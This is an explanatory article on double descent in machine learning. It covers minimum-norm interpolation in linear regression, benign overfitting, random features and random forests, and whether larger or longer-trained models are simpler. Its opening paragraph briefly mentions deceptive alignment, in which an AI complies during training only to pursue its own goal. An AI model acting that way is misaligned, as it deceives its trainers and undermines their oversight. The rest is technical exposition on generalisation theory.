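# Double descent, and whether training past zero training error selects simpler models

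## The double descent curve and the question it raises

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows or trains for longer. The peak occurs near the point where the model can first fit its training data exactly. Statisticians had long treated an exact fit as a warning sign, so the second fall needs an explanation. The usual explanation is that many different models fit the data beyond the peak, and training picks a simple one. The same idea appears in arguments about deceptive alignment, in which an AI model behaves as its trainers want during training only because doing so serves some other goal of its own.

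### Models, training and error

A model is a rule that turns an input into a prediction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, each given as a number between 0 and 1. A very small model for this task multiplies the colour by one number and the softness by another, adds the results, and predicts "good" if the total is above one half. The two multipliers are the model's weights. A neural network has far more weights, often millions, and passes its input through several layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers.

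Training sets the weights using examples whose correct answers, or labels, are known. Here, these are mangoes the shopper has already tasted. The training error is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong, so 3 mistakes on 20 mangoes is a training error of 15%. The test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. In regression, where the answer is a quantity rather than a category, the test error is the average squared error on those examples. A model with low test error generalises well.

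Training error is a poor guide for adjusting weights, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. Training algorithms therefore lower the training loss, a quantity that varies gradually with the weights. One choice is the average squared difference between the model's total and the label, which is 1 for a good mango and 0 for a bad one. This loss can keep falling after training error reaches zero. For example, a good mango with a total of 0.6 already counts as correct, but a total of 0.9 gives a lower loss.

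The standard algorithm is gradient descent. At each step it computes, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in common use, estimates this from one example or a small batch at a time. One pass through the training data is an epoch. For a model that only multiplies and adds, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

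new weights = old weights − step size × (prediction − label) × input

Suppose both weights start at 0 and the first mango has colour 0.5, softness 0.8 and label 1. The model's total is 0, so prediction minus label is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.08, and the total for this mango rises from 0 to 0.089. A training run consists of many thousands of such steps. Practitioners often add weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, or early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data stops improving.

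### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

Real labels contain mistakes and chance variation, so fitting them closely can make a model's predictions worse. For example, suppose ten noisy measurements are scattered around a gentle curve. A straight line, which has two weights, underfits because it misses the bend. A polynomial with ten weights can pass through all ten points, but it then overfits by reproducing the measurement errors, and it may swing widely between the points.

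The bias–variance trade-off puts this in numbers. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training a fresh model on each. The bias is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth; the variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error,

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part that no model can remove. Adding weights tends to lower the bias and raise the variance, so the sum first falls and then rises, tracing a U. On this account the best model sits at the bottom of the U, well short of an exact fit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

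Based on experiments with several kinds of model, Belkin and colleagues extended the U into a longer curve, which they named double descent. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which this is possible. As model size increases, test error follows the U up to the threshold, peaks there, and then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U. Models past the threshold are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights (adjustable numbers) than they need to fit the training data. For a model with a single output, the threshold is near the point where the number of weights equals the number of training examples. With more outputs, the threshold is at a larger model size, so even a very large network can be below it.

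In a linear model exactly at the threshold, usually only one setting of the weights fits the training data. That setting has to fit all the noise, and a slightly different training set would have produced a very different one. With more weights, many settings fit, and some are far less sensitive to the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore attributes the peak to the variance term, which can explode near the threshold and shrink again beyond it. The formula above still holds throughout, but variance does not always grow with model size. The same text cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

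The horizontal axis can show training time instead of model size, as Huang and Deng (2026) note in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The interpolation threshold is then the point in training when an exact fit first becomes possible. Theorists have derived the curve over model size exactly for linear regression and a few related models, but Huang and Deng write that a complete theory for deep networks is still missing.

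### Early sightings, and networks that fit random labels

The peak was found long before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in linear classifiers on artificial data by varying the number of training examples rather than the size of the model. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings with very large models, performance improves as soon as the ratio of examples to weights moves away from 1 in either direction. (*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) dates Opper's first account to 1989.) In 2000 Duin varied the number of input features and showed curves much like the modern ones on real data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) attributes the peaks that appear when varying the number of examples and those that appear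 when varying the number of features to the same instability.

Loog and colleagues point out that some of this early work found no peak for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest gap. It improved steadily in experiments where minimum-norm regression peaked. So the peak depends on how a method sets its weights as well as on how many it has. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the pattern drew little attention for so long because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, and because penalties on the weights or early stopping flatten the peak.

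Wide interest came with deep networks, particularly after an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached zero training error, though its test error was 90%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network again reached zero training error, and its test error was 14% without weight decay or random cropping of the images. Adding both lowered test error only to 11%. When the experimenters randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased.

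Training fitted the network to 50,000 random labels, so it can reach models that memorise their data. The network's generalisation on real labels therefore can't be explained by training reaching only a small, well-behaved subset of the models the network can express.

### Inductive bias

When several models fit perfectly, something other than the data has to decide between them. Three points lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so does every curve of the form

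y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. At x = 3 the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. All three have zero training error, and the measurements contain no reason to prefer one.

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one perfect fit over another. Wilson gives an example of a deliberate bias, a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that weighs more heavily on the higher powers. Given points on a line, the method returns the line, because the line fits them with the smallest penalty. Given pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit that too. The implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm, with no penalty added on purpose. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) argued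 from experiments that something other than network size limits what a network learns, and suggested an implicit preference for small weights.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers who call this a preference for simplicity have used the word in at least four ways. The first is a small norm, where the norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. The fit with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm solution. The second is smoothness, which means the predictions change gradually as the input changes. The third is a short description length, where description length is the number of bits in the shortest description of a function or model. The fourth is low sharpness, where sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly.

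Smoothness and description length can disagree about which curve is simpler, even on five points. Let x run from 1 to 5 and let the values be −0.28, −0.54, −0.75, −0.91 and −0.99, rounded from sin(6x). The curve sin(6x) fits these points but goes through almost a full cycle between each point and the next. The curve sin((6 − 2π)x) takes the same values at whole numbers and falls gradually from the first point to the last. The second curve is much simpler by smoothness, but the first is simpler by description length because its formula is shorter. The description-length result also depends on the language used, and would reverse in a language with a short name for 6 − 2π. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related point about the family of curves sin(αx), which has only one adjustable number but can separate any number of suitably placed points into two classes in every possible way.

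Norm and sharpness have a different weakness, because they depend on the weights, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, if part of a network multiplies a positive input by one weight and the result by another, weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 10 and 0.1. But the norm is 1.4 for the first pair and 10 for the second. Sharpness also differs, since adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by a tenth with the first pair and doubles it with the second. Huang and Deng note that in many common networks such rescaling can change sharpness arbitrarily without changing any prediction. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models the loss has the same curvature at every perfect fit, so sharpness cannot distinguish between these fits, even though their norms differ.

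A small norm does not guarantee low test error either. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution for a set of handwritten digits. Using the raw images, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a filter, the norm rose to 390 and the test error halved. Because the two solutions use different inputs, the comparison does not show whether norm predicts test error well among fits to the same inputs.

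Whether simplicity in any of these senses explains good generalisation is in dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning how little flexibility the class has to fit arbitrary data. The newer accounts speak of the simplicity of an individual model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem there. Calling a small norm "simple", they say, lends it an authority that nobody has earned by proof. Wilson holds that a suitable theorem has existed for decades. If a model has a description of K bits in a language fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

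test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. Take 50,000 examples, zero training error and 95% confidence. A description of 10,000 bits guarantees a test error of at most 26%, while one of a million bits gives a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee. Wilson cites a bound of this family that holds the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

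Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. Both sides can accept the bounds, which apply to any trained network that compresses well but do not explain why training should produce one.

### Larger models and longer training

The simplicity explanation contains two claims that need separate evidence. The size claim is that among models that fit the training data, larger ones are simpler. Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger class of models contains more perfect fits, so its simplest fit can be simpler than any in the smaller class. Suppose a model fits the data whenever its weights add up to 1. A single weight must then have norm 1, but four weights of a quarter each have norm one half. This argument assumes that training finds the simplest fit or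 something close to it, since the larger class also contains more erratic fits than the smaller one.

The time claim is that training the same model for longer, after it already fits, makes it simpler. The argument from larger classes doesn't support this, because training longer doesn't change the set of available fits. The time claim can fail in the mango model, where each step is proportional to the difference between prediction and label, so the weights stop moving once every prediction is exact. With other losses, which never reach zero, or with weight decay or the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the weights can keep moving after training error reaches zero. Where they go, and whether norm, sharpness or anything else shrinks, depends on the case.

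A falling test error can't settle either claim on its own, because a model can improve on new data without becoming simpler in any of the four senses. Evidence for the simplicity explanation has to show which model training reaches, among those that fit the training data, and in what sense that model is simple. Evidence for the time claim also has to show that the model becomes simpler as training continues.

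## Linear regression with more unknowns than data points

Linear regression predicts a quantity with a weighted sum of the input's numerical features. Each training example gives one equation in the unknown weights. With fewer weights than examples, noisy equations usually have no exact solution, so least squares picks the weights that minimize the total squared error. When there are more weights than examples, there are normally infinitely many exact solutions, and theorists can calculate exactly which one training reaches and how well it predicts.

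Some of the results carry over to neural networks. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that training can change the weights of a very large network so little that its output is almost a linear function of those changes. The comparison with linear regression fails for networks that learn new features as they train.

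### Which solution training reaches

Take a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5. A perfect fit satisfies

w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5,

which holds for (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and every other point on the line through them. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The prediction is 5 too low, so the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1) to the weights. The prediction rises to 2.5, and the next step adds (0.25, 0.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

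Every step adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights, because the update rule multiplies the error by the input. The weights therefore stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), and the only perfect fit on that line is (1, 2). This is the minimum-norm solution, because any other perfect fit differs from it by a multiple of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), and so has a larger norm by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, (5, 0) is (1, 2) plus (4, −2), and its squared norm is 5 + 20 = 25.

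The argument works for any number of examples. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the final weights are also a combination of them. Any other perfect fit makes the same predictions on those inputs, so it equals these weights plus a vector perpendicular to every input, which makes it longer. Hastie and colleagues give this proof for gradient descent with small enough steps. Stochastic gradient descent also adds only multiples of training inputs, so it reaches the same solution if it starts at zero and converges to an exact fit.

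The fit that training reaches depends on the starting weights. From (4, 0) the prediction is only 1 too low, and training adds 0.2 × (1, 2) to reach (4.2, 0.4). This fit has a norm of 4.2, compared with 2.2 for (1, 2). It is the perfect fit closest to the starting point, since no step can remove the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the data. So the implicit bias of gradient descent is towards weights near the starting point, which means small weights only if training starts at or near zero.

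### Why the error peaks at the threshold

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct labels are 1 and 1.1. If noise raises the second label to 1.2, the only weights that fit both labels exactly are (1, 2). The label error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1 in the second weight because solving the equations divides it by 0.1, the difference between the inputs in the second feature. For a new input of (1, 1), the model predicts 3 instead of 2.

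Singular values measure this effect by giving the extent of the training inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Here they are about 1.4 and 0.07. An exact fit divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value, so a small singular value greatly amplifies the noise.

*Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts) identifies three conditions that must all hold for the test error to spike. The training inputs must have a small but non-zero singular value. Even the best linear model must leave errors in the training labels along the corresponding direction. And the test inputs must extend along the direction in which the training inputs barely vary. In experiments on house prices, diabetes, life expectancy and one artificial data set, the peak shrank or vanished when any one of these conditions was missing. The label errors need not be random, since a curved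 relationship that a linear model can't capture has the same effect.

The smallest singular values tend to occur where the number of examples matches the number of features. Nakkiran (2019) explains why in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. When there are few examples and many features, each new input points mostly in a direction that the earlier inputs did not cover. When there are almost as many examples as features, a new input lies almost entirely within the directions already covered, with only a small component in the last remaining direction. The fit has to determine a weight from that small component. Further examples add information about the same direction, and the singular value grows again.

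*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) proves a matching result for model size. Below the threshold, adding a feature can lower the smallest singular value but never raise it. From the threshold onwards, adding a feature never lowers it. The peak still depends on which features the model uses. For example, McKelvey describes a set of waves, measured at evenly spaced points, whose singular values stay equal all the way to the threshold, so adding features up to that point does not increase the amplification of noise.

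### How large the peak is, and how far the error falls afterwards

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived exact formulas for a standard case. There are n examples and p features, each feature is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label noise has variance s². The part of the test error that comes from fitting this noise is

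variance = s² · p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1,

variance = s² · n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

Between these ranges its expected value is infinite. If the model includes every feature that affects the label, the bias term is zero up to the threshold. Beyond it,

bias = (1 − n/p) × squared norm of the true weights.

The bias arises because the n training inputs span only n of the p dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in the others. On average, n random directions capture a fraction n/p of the squared norm of the true weights, and the fit misses the rest.

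The table below uses n = 100, s² = 1 and true weights with a squared norm of 4. The error column is the sum of variance and bias, without the noise in the test labels. The last column gives the average squared norm of the fitted weights, which Hastie and colleagues calculated for very large n and p.

| Features p | Variance | Bias | Error | Squared norm of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 5.02 |
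| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.36 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 | 0.51 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 4 here. In the second descent, the error falls to a minimum of about 3 near 200 features, then climbs back towards 4. It stays well above the 1.02 of the model with 50 features. Hastie and colleagues show that when all features have equal variance and the model includes every relevant one, the lowest error always lies below the threshold. If the squared norm of the true weights is no larger than the noise variance, every fit beyond the threshold does worse than predicting zero.

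The second descent can reach a lower test error than the first when small models leave out relevant features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 100 relevant features, 40 examples and a model that uses a random selection of the features. The omitted features act as extra noise. When the true weights have squared norm 1 and the noise variance is 0.04, their formula gives a test error, here including the noise, of 1.04 with no features. The error is higher for every other model up to the threshold, but falls to 0.67 with all 100 features. This advantage depends largely on the random selection. If the squared true weights fall off in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the model takes the features in that order, the same formula gives about 0.12 with 14 features and still 0.67 with all 100.

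Hastie and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which a few hidden quantities determine the label and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Extra features average out the noise, so the test error keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold. This is closer to the behaviour of large networks than the results in the table are.

Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm fit, as the argument from larger classes requires, and this supports the size claim for the norm. For example, adding a third feature with value 2 to the input (1, 2) reduces the norm of that fit from 2.24 to 1.67. But a smaller norm does not always mean a smaller error. In the table, the squared norm falls from 3.0 to 0.5 between 200 and 1000 features, while the error rises from 3.0 to 3.7. The true weights have a squared norm of 4, so the larger model's weights are much too small.

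### More data can hurt, and a norm penalty can prevent it

Adding examples to a fixed model moves it towards the threshold from the other side. Nakkiran's main example has 1,000 features, noise variance 0.01 and true weights of norm 1. The formulas above give an error of 0.19 with 900 examples and 1.11 with 990, which is worse than always predicting zero. With 1,100 examples, the error falls to 0.10. The bias falls steadily as examples are added, but near the threshold the variance grows much faster than the bias falls. With 900 examples, there are 100 spare dimensions in which to find small weights that fit the noise, but with 990 there are only ten. Nakkiran's simulations closely followed the predicted curve.

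The usual remedy is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. The penalty changes the factor by which each direction amplifies noise from 1/σ, where σ is the direction's singular value, to σ/(σ² + λ), which stays small even when σ is close to zero. In the example with two nearly parallel inputs, a penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the larger factor from 14 to about 0.7. However, the model no longer fits the training data exactly.

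In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that the best penalty removes the peak in the equal-variance case. The best λ is p·s² divided by the squared norm of the true weights, whatever the number of examples, and with this λ more data never raises the expected error. For the case in the table, λ is 25 at p = 100, and their formula gives an error of about 1.6 at the threshold, where the unpenalised error is infinite. They also proved, for models fitted to the input's components along randomly chosen directions, that a larger model is never worse if each size has its best penalty.

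These guarantees depend on the data. The same paper gives a two-feature counterexample in which 98% of examples carry a clean label about the first feature and 2% carry a very noisy label about the second. Even with the best penalty for each number of examples, the expected error is slightly higher with two examples than with one. The penalty did work well beyond linear regression, in experiments where Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer image networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, without adding label noise. With little or no weight decay, the test error peaked as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, the error fell almost steadily, although no single setting was best for every width.

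The peak therefore comes from fitting with almost no penalty, and can be avoided even when there are as many weights as examples. For features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues show that fitting with the best penalty predicts better than the minimum-norm solution at every model size. They also find that, in their example with hidden quantities, the best penalty shrinks to zero once the model is large enough. An exact fit is then the best choice within this family of methods, even though the labels are noisy.

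### When fitting the noise does little harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The inputs must vary strongly in far fewer directions than there are examples. They must also vary a little, by roughly similar amounts, in far more other directions than there are examples. The total variance over all directions must not be too large relative to the number of examples.

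Under these conditions the strong directions carry most of what the model needs to predict, and the weak ones absorb the noise. New inputs barely extend along the weak directions, so the noise stored there has little effect on predictions. Bartlett and colleagues show that the damage from noise is, up to a constant factor,

s² × (k/n + n/R),

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. R equals the actual number when all the weak directions have the same variance. They prove this as both an upper and a lower limit, so the minimum-norm solution can't escape the damage when the conditions fail.

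Suppose there are 100 examples, five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. The bracket is 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06. The weak directions act almost exactly like a norm penalty of λ = 10 on the weights of the strong ones, shrinking them by about 9%. The model fits every label, but its predictions are close to those of a ridge regression on the strong directions alone, which does not fit every label.

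Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) showed in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* that, with normally distributed features, fitting the noise adds at least roughly s²·n/p to the test error of any interpolating method, even one that knows the true weights. This added error is negligible only when features far outnumber examples. The minimum-norm solution dilutes the noise by spreading weight across many features, but this also dilutes the signal, which they describe as "bleeding" into other features. Suppose the truth is the constant 1, measured at ten evenly spaced points, and the features are 100 waves of increasing frequency. The constant is one of these features, and nine faster waves also equal 1 at all ten points. The minimum-norm solution divides the weight equally among these ten features, so the constant gets 0.1 and the other nine share the remaining 0.9.

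Using as few features as possible is another kind of simplicity, but Muthukumar and colleagues prove that it has the opposite fault. Methods that interpolate with few features, such as minimising the sum of the absolute weights, can recover a signal that depends on few features, but they also concentrate the noise in a few features, where it does more damage than if it were spread across many.

Most of these exact results assume Gaussian or nearly Gaussian features. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) uses independent Gaussian features to explain double descent but notes that such features often have little practical use. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend heavily on whether the data is Gaussian, including for the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

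### The choice of features decides what counts as simple

Changing a feature's units can change which function training selects. Suppose the second feature in the input (1, 2) is a length in centimetres. The minimum-norm solution (1, 2) predicts 1 for a new input of (1, 0). If the length is measured in millimetres instead, the training input becomes (1, 20), and the minimum-norm solution is about (0.012, 0.249). This solution still predicts 5 for the training example, but it predicts 0.012 for the new input. The length itself is the same in both cases, and each solution has the smallest norm for the units used.

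The same effect explains a popular demonstration of double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues fitted polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point swung wildly between them. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, also passed through every point but stayed close to the true curve. The demonstration seems to show that a very large model finds a simple curve without any help.

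A reader pointed out in the comments that the high-degree fit did well because of its features, which were Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one member for each degree. In their usual form, the polynomials of higher degree are smaller on average over the interval, with a typical size of 1/√(2k + 1) at degree k. To contribute as much as the constant term, the polynomial of degree 1,000 therefore needs a weight about 45 times as large, which adds about 2,000 times as much to the squared norm, so a preference for small weights becomes a preference for low degrees. When the reader rescaled the polynomials to equal size, the high-degree fit "grossly" overfitted, though in a different way from the fit near the threshold.

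Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues agreed and ran the rescaled version. They described the result as a relatively smooth curve with narrow spikes. Its test error was still much lower than that of the degree-20 polynomial, which behaved badly almost everywhere. They also cited theory suggesting that rescaling does not remove double descent. Changing the features therefore preserves the peak in test error but loses the close match to the true curve. In the original demonstration, the minimum-norm solution was smooth only because the chosen features could represent smooth curves with small coefficients. Muthukumar and colleagues make the same point about wave features, where the minimum-norm solution recovers a low-frequency signal if the low-frequency waves are scaled up enough before fitting.

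### Longer training

The time claim fails in this case. In the one-equation example, the norm of the weights starts at 0, is 1.12 after one step, 1.68 after two and 1.96 after three, and approaches 2.24 as the fit becomes exact. With many examples, if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough, the weight along each direction moves steadily towards its final value, so the norm rises throughout training. The weights move fastest along directions with large singular values. Once the fit is exact, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing, as in the mango model.

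Training fits the directions with the smallest singular values last, and noise adds the most error in those directions. Stopping early leaves them partly unfitted, which Hastie and colleagues note closely resembles a norm penalty. When the features have equal variance, some penalty works better than none, so training to an exact fit is usually a mistake. The test error can still fall, rise and fall again during training if some weights converge much faster than others, but the norm rises throughout.

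From a different starting point, (4, 4), the prediction is too high, and training lowers the norm from 5.7 to 2.9 as the weights move to (2.6, 1.2). This simplification also ends when the fit becomes exact. In a summary of Nakkiran's paper, Rohin Shah likewise wrote that minimum-norm fitting could explain double descent over the size of the model or data set, but not over training time. Double descent over training time would require training to memorise the noise in one way and then adjust the weights to memorise it in a better way, which Shah found implausible. Shah also ruled out a norm penalty as the explanation, because a penalty applies throughout training rather than starting at the threshold.

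The one-equation example shows a gap in the last argument. If training starts again at (4, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.01, the prediction error roughly halves at each step, so within about ten steps the weights are close to (4.2, 0.4) and the fit is almost exact. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of near-perfect fits towards (1, 2), halving the remaining distance about every 700 steps. The norm falls from 4.2 to 2.2 while the training loss stays close to zero. The penalty acts from the first step, but almost all of its effect on the norm comes after the model has fitted the data.

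## Random features and random forests on handwritten digits

Linear regression can fit complicated functions if its features are non-linear functions of the input. The experiments that gave double descent its name used this method, small neural networks and forests of decision trees to recognise handwritten digits. They appeared in a preprint, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), and in a journal the following year. Later critics reproduced the curves but denied that the larger models in them are more complex.

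### Random Fourier features

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, each a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Each random Fourier feature has 784 random numbers, drawn from a bell curve. It multiplies each pixel by the corresponding number, adds the results, and takes the cosine and sine of the total. Belkin and colleagues treat the pair as a single complex number. For an image of only two pixels, with values 1 and 0.5, and random numbers 0.3 and −0.2, the total is 0.2, so the feature is the pair cos 0.2 = 0.98 and sin 0.2 = 0.20.

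The random numbers stay fixed, and training sets only the weights that multiply the features. The model is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, and fitting it is a linear regression. When several solutions fit the data exactly, Belkin and colleagues directly compute the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent started from zero weights would also reach.

With 10,000 training images, the test error followed a U as features were added and then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The norm of the weights also peaked there and then fell. Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

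As the number of features grows, the model approaches a kernel machine, which predicts using a measure of similarity that falls smoothly with the distance between two images. The kernel machine predicted better than every model with a finite number of features.

### The Occam explanation

To explain why larger models predict better past the peak, Belkin and colleagues assume that the true rule in problems like these is smooth, so a smooth fit tends to predict better than a jagged one. They measure smoothness with a norm that is larger for functions containing more of the fast waves. Choosing the smoothest function that fits the data is then a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation compatible with the observations.

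The kernel machine gives the smoothest fit, which a model with finitely many features may not be able to reproduce. Each added feature lets the model approximate that fit more closely. At the threshold, the only available fit may be very jagged. With more features, the smallest-norm fit becomes smoother, and the test error falls.

An example with ten points on a line shows the effect. Each feature is zero on one side of a random point and a straight slope on the other. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm of the fit from about 695 to about 159, and the curve looked smoother.

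These norms include a correction for the number of features. Without it, the norm can fall as features are added even if the function stays the same. For example, if every feature is duplicated, the minimum-norm solution splits each weight equally between the two copies, which lowers the norm of the weights by a factor of 1.4 without changing any prediction. Going from 40 to 4,000 features could lower the uncorrected norm tenfold in this way.

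Another experiment by Belkin and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring the function itself. The labels come from a sum of waves around a circle, and the norm weights each wave by its frequency, regardless of how many waves the model contains. With 256 examples, the norm and the test error both peaked when the model had 256 waves and fell as more were added, even when the labels contained no noise.

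Belkin and colleagues also prove a result for noiseless labels. Let h* be the true function, and let h be any function that fits n training points scattered evenly at random over a cube in d dimensions. With high probability, the largest gap between h and h* is less than

A · exp(−B · (n / log n)^(1/d)) · (norm of h* + norm of h),

where A and B are constants. The difference between h and h* is zero at every training point, and a function with a small norm can't rise far between closely spaced zeros. The minimum-norm fit therefore has the best guarantee. But the guarantee improves very slowly with more data when there are many dimensions. With 784 dimensions, going from ten thousand examples to a million raises (n / log n)^(1/d) only from 1.009 to 1.014. For digits, the main support for the explanation is the experiments.

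### A network that trains both layers

Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, a row of units between the pixels and the outputs, on 4,000 images of digits. A network with H hidden units has 795 · H + 10 weights. Each image has ten target values, one for each possible digit, so the threshold was near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. The test error again peaked near the threshold and fell for larger networks.

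The evidence that these larger networks are simpler is indirect. Belkin and colleagues plotted the networks' errors but not their norms, and described the second descent as compatible with a conjectured preference for small norms. They also trained the networks differently on the two sides of the threshold. Each network below it started from the trained weights of a smaller one, and training stopped once the training error reached zero. The networks above it started from random weights and always trained for 6,000 epochs. When they used random starting weights throughout, the results varied more, but double descent was "still clearly discernible".

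These experiments test only the claim about model size. The regressions have no training time, and Belkin and colleagues compared the networks only at the end of training.

### Random forests

A decision tree sorts images through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. Each image ends up in one leaf, and the tree predicts the average label of the training images in that leaf. A tree with more leaves fits the training data more closely. Once all the labels within each leaf agree, the fit is perfect and further splits can't improve it.

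Belkin and colleagues extended the horizontal axis beyond that point by adding trees instead of leaves. Each new tree also fits the training data perfectly, but it differs from the others because the algorithm considers only a random selection of pixels at each split. The forest averages the predictions of its trees. The test error peaked around the switch from leaves to trees and fell again as the number of trees grew.

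Averaging trees that each fit the training data perfectly gives a forest that also fits it perfectly, but more smoothly. Suppose a training image labelled 0 is gradually changed into one labelled 1, and three trees switch their prediction from 0 to 1 at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along. Their average then rises in three steps of a third instead of a single jump. The forest is therefore simpler in that it is smoother, although nothing in the method minimises a norm. It isn't simpler to store, since 20 trees take up about 20 times as many bits as one.

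Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern with boosting, which builds small trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors. They added trees until the fit was nearly exact and then averaged several such models.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the forest experiment and then varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off as the trees gained leaves. With the number of leaves per tree fixed, it fell and levelled off as the forest gained trees. Neither curve had a second descent. The double descent curve consists of part of the first curve followed by part of the second, with the peak where they join. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching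 earlier from adding leaves to adding trees. Test error could also fall a second time in models that never fitted the training data perfectly. They found the same results with boosting.

Curth and colleagues prove that, past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution for regression on random features is equivalent to a two-stage procedure, although the regression seems to have only one quantity to increase. The first stage finds the n perpendicular directions that the training inputs span, without using the labels. The second fits one weight for each direction by ordinary least squares. For example, the single training input (1, 2) with label 5 spans one direction, and its length along it is 2.24. The fitted weight is 5/2.24 = 2.24. A new input of (1, 0) extends 0.45 along this direction, so the prediction is 1, which matches the minimum-norm solution's prediction.

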